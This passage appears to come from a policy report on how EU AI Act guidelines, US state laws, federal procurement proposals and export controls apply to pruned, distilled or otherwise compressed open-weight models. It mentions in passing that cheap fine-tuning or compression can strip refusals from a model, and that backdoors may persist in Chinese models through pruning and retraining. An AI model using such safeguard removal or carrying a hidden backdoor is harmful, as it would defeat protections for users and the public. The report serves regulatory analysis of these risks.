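Deliberately removing safeguards is also cheap. In a joint report on Chinese models, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of removing them from the newest open-weight model by Zhipu, a Chinese company, at "a few thousand dollars in compute". That would be far less than a third of the cost of training such a model.

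The European Commission argues for a high threshold because the Act has to balance innovation with regulation. According to its *General FAQ*, not every fine-tuned or modified model should count as a new one, and the Commission expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* pointed out that many European businesses do not develop general-purpose models of their own. Hugging Face hosts millions of models, many from students and hobbyists, few of whom could maintain a compliance file for each upload.

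A compute test is also easy to apply in advance, because a group knows roughly how many tokens it will process before it starts. It can find out how compression changed refusals only after the work is done. More computation usually gives a modifier more scope to add new abilities, so the test is a reasonable way to find models that have become more capable.

The main objection is that the test measures how much compute is used, while the harm from compression usually comes from what a model loses. A run that costs a few cents can remove refusals. Judged on compute alone, a group could release a pruned model that had lost half its refusals and have no obligations to the AI Office.

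The guidelines leave some room for a modification below the one-third threshold to count, because the figure is only an indicator. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission assesses significant change case by case. A modification that used little compute but stripped the safeguards from a model with systemic risk might well count. But the Commission's FAQ describes the exceptional circumstances "specifically" as those above one third, so a group that relied on the threshold would have a good defence.

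It is also unclear how the guidelines treat modifications that make a model narrower. The publishers of one pruned Kimi K3 describe its abilities outside English and code as "broken", which is surely a significant change in generality. Read literally, the guidelines could make them providers because they damaged the model. The Commission probably did not intend this, since it is concerned with new capabilities and risks.

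Lowering the threshold would not solve the safety problem by itself. If Cerebras had become a provider by pruning Qwen3-Coder, it would have had to provide a copyright policy, a summary of the calibration texts and perhaps some documentation. It would not have had to test refusals, because Qwen3-Coder's training used well under 10^25 operations. A rule better aimed at safety would require anyone whose published modified model passes a certain number of downloads to report refusals before and after the change.

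### Who is responsible instead

When a group compresses a model without becoming a provider, the original developer remains responsible for the original model. A company that builds the compressed version into a product takes on the Act's separate duties for AI systems, which depend on what the product does. The developer and the company may not know what the compression changed, and these rules do not require the group that compressed the model to tell them.

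This division does not apply when the developer has kept its model out of Europe. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, upstream developers keep their obligations unless they explicitly exclude distribution in the EU. If they do, the guidelines treat the company that puts the model into a European product as the model's provider, however little it changed the model. Meta's use policy for Llama 4 denies a licence to companies based in the EU but lets people there use products that contain the model. It is debatable whether that amounts to a full exclusion. A company planning to sell a product containing a pruned Llama-4-Scout would need legal advice on this before considering computation.

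### The Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The chapter allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than another model, called the safe reference model.

The reference model must have been through the chapter's full risk assessment, or have been on the market before the chapter appeared. The provider also needs enough insight into its design, behaviour and safeguards. The new model then qualifies for a particular risk if three conditions hold:

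- The provider foresees no materially different way for the model to cause that harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, apart from negligible differences.
- The provider knows of no change in the model's behaviour or safeguards that could increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect an increase.

The main benefit is that the provider need not bring in independent outside evaluators for that risk.

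Most compressed models seem likely to meet the capability condition because they score lower than their originals, but a few would fail it after retraining. For example, HyperNova beat its original, gpt-oss-120b, on a coding test, and better coding ability could help with cyberattacks.

The last condition is the hardest for a compressed model to meet honestly. A provider that measured a loss of refusals would know that the safeguards had changed. One that measured nothing could claim not to know of any change, but researchers have now published enough cases of weakened refusals to give it reasonable grounds for suspicion. The obvious way to support the claim would be to test refusals in both the original and compressed models.

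In practice the provision helps developers that compress their own large models. An outside group would first have to become the provider of a model with systemic risk, which requires more than 3 × 10^24 operations even under the fixed figure. That is over 300 times as many as NVIDIA used on the pruned Llama. The Code also binds only companies that sign it, and Meta has refused to sign.

### State laws in the United States

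California, New York and Illinois aim their AI safety laws at a few very large developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Its strictest requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

When a developer builds on an earlier model, SB 53 counts the computation used for the original training run as well as for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. But pruning a large model does not in itself make someone a frontier developer, because the law defines one as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computation themselves. NVIDIA's work on the pruned Llama fell short of that threshold by a factor of about 11,000, and REAP's calibration by a factor of about seven million.

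New York came closest to regulating compression. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the computation cost more than $5 million. A distillation above that cost would have been covered even if it used far fewer than 10^26 operations. Pruning without distillation would not have been covered, nor would the Minitron models, because their originals were much too small to be frontier models. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a company planning to distil a frontier model should check its definition.

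Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An ordinary group that releases compressed models is not a large frontier developer, so the audits would not cover its models.

### Chinese models in federal contracts

The proposals in Washington are more relevant to compression than the state laws because they concern a model's origin. Many popular base models are Chinese, and American companies have compressed several of them. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the use of such models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations, which are not law. They include barring "China-developed models" from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

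Cerebras, an American company, pruned MiniMax-M2, but MiniMax trained the weights. A federal contractor could use the pruned model if "developed" refers to whoever produced the final file, but not if it refers to whoever trained the model.

The chairs' reasoning points towards the broader meaning. In their foreword, they warn that companies can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products, and that each copy carries "the original model’s training and behavior". Expert pruning fits this description closely because the remaining experts keep their original weights. Senator Tom Cotton had made a related argument in July, urging the administration to bar agencies and contractors from using Chinese models. In a letter reported in Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*, he warned of hidden backdoors and argued that audits give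 only limited assurance. Pruning could remove a backdoor by chance, but it isn't a reliable way to do so.

In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to the official notice quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Multiverse's DeepSeek R1 Slim seems to fit that wording, even though it lacks the original's political restrictions. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order does not cover national security systems. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the order does not stop private companies or individuals from using DeepSeek.

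A ban that covers derivatives needs a limit. A group might prune a Chinese model and then retrain it on trillions of tokens, or it might train a new American model on a Chinese model's answers, in which case the new model would contain no Chinese weights. The EU's one-third test could set that limit in the first case, and under it the pruned MiniMax-M2 would clearly still be MiniMax's model. The test would be less useful for security, because a backdoor might survive a lot of retraining.

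Agencies would also have trouble finding the derivatives. Cisco found that a country-of-origin label can hide the earlier models a product depends on (Townsend, 2026, *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?*). The House chairs propose an AI bill of materials, which would help when suppliers are honest.

The software industry is resisting broad restrictions. In *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, Dille (2026) reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance wanted Congress to protect access to open weights because they lower costs across many industries.

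### Export controls

American export controls generally do not cover weights that anyone can download, because the main regulations exclude technology and software published without restrictions on further distribution. An American group can therefore post a pruned model publicly without an export licence, even though people in China can download it. It is less certain that the exclusion applies to a gated page, because a publisher that approves only selected people has arguably not made the model public.

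In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to control exports of the weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule did not cover published weights, and the department abandoned it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

The Entity List, a US Commerce Department blacklist, restricts what people may send to a listed company. It does not ban the use of that company's models. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is on the list, and Cerebras has published pruned versions of Zhipu's GLM models. Downloading a GLM model and publishing a smaller version does not send Zhipu anything the regulations control, but giving Zhipu an unpublished checkpoint or private pruning software might.

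Officials have considered adding more Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, to the list. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* reports that they returned to such measures after new Chinese open-weight models were released, though an outright ban could be almost impossible to enforce because the weights can be downloaded.

China may restrict the supply of models first. FDD (2026), an American think tank, described a debate in Beijing in July over export controls on China's own models. Such controls could leave groups elsewhere with fewer new models to compress, but would not remove weights already downloaded.
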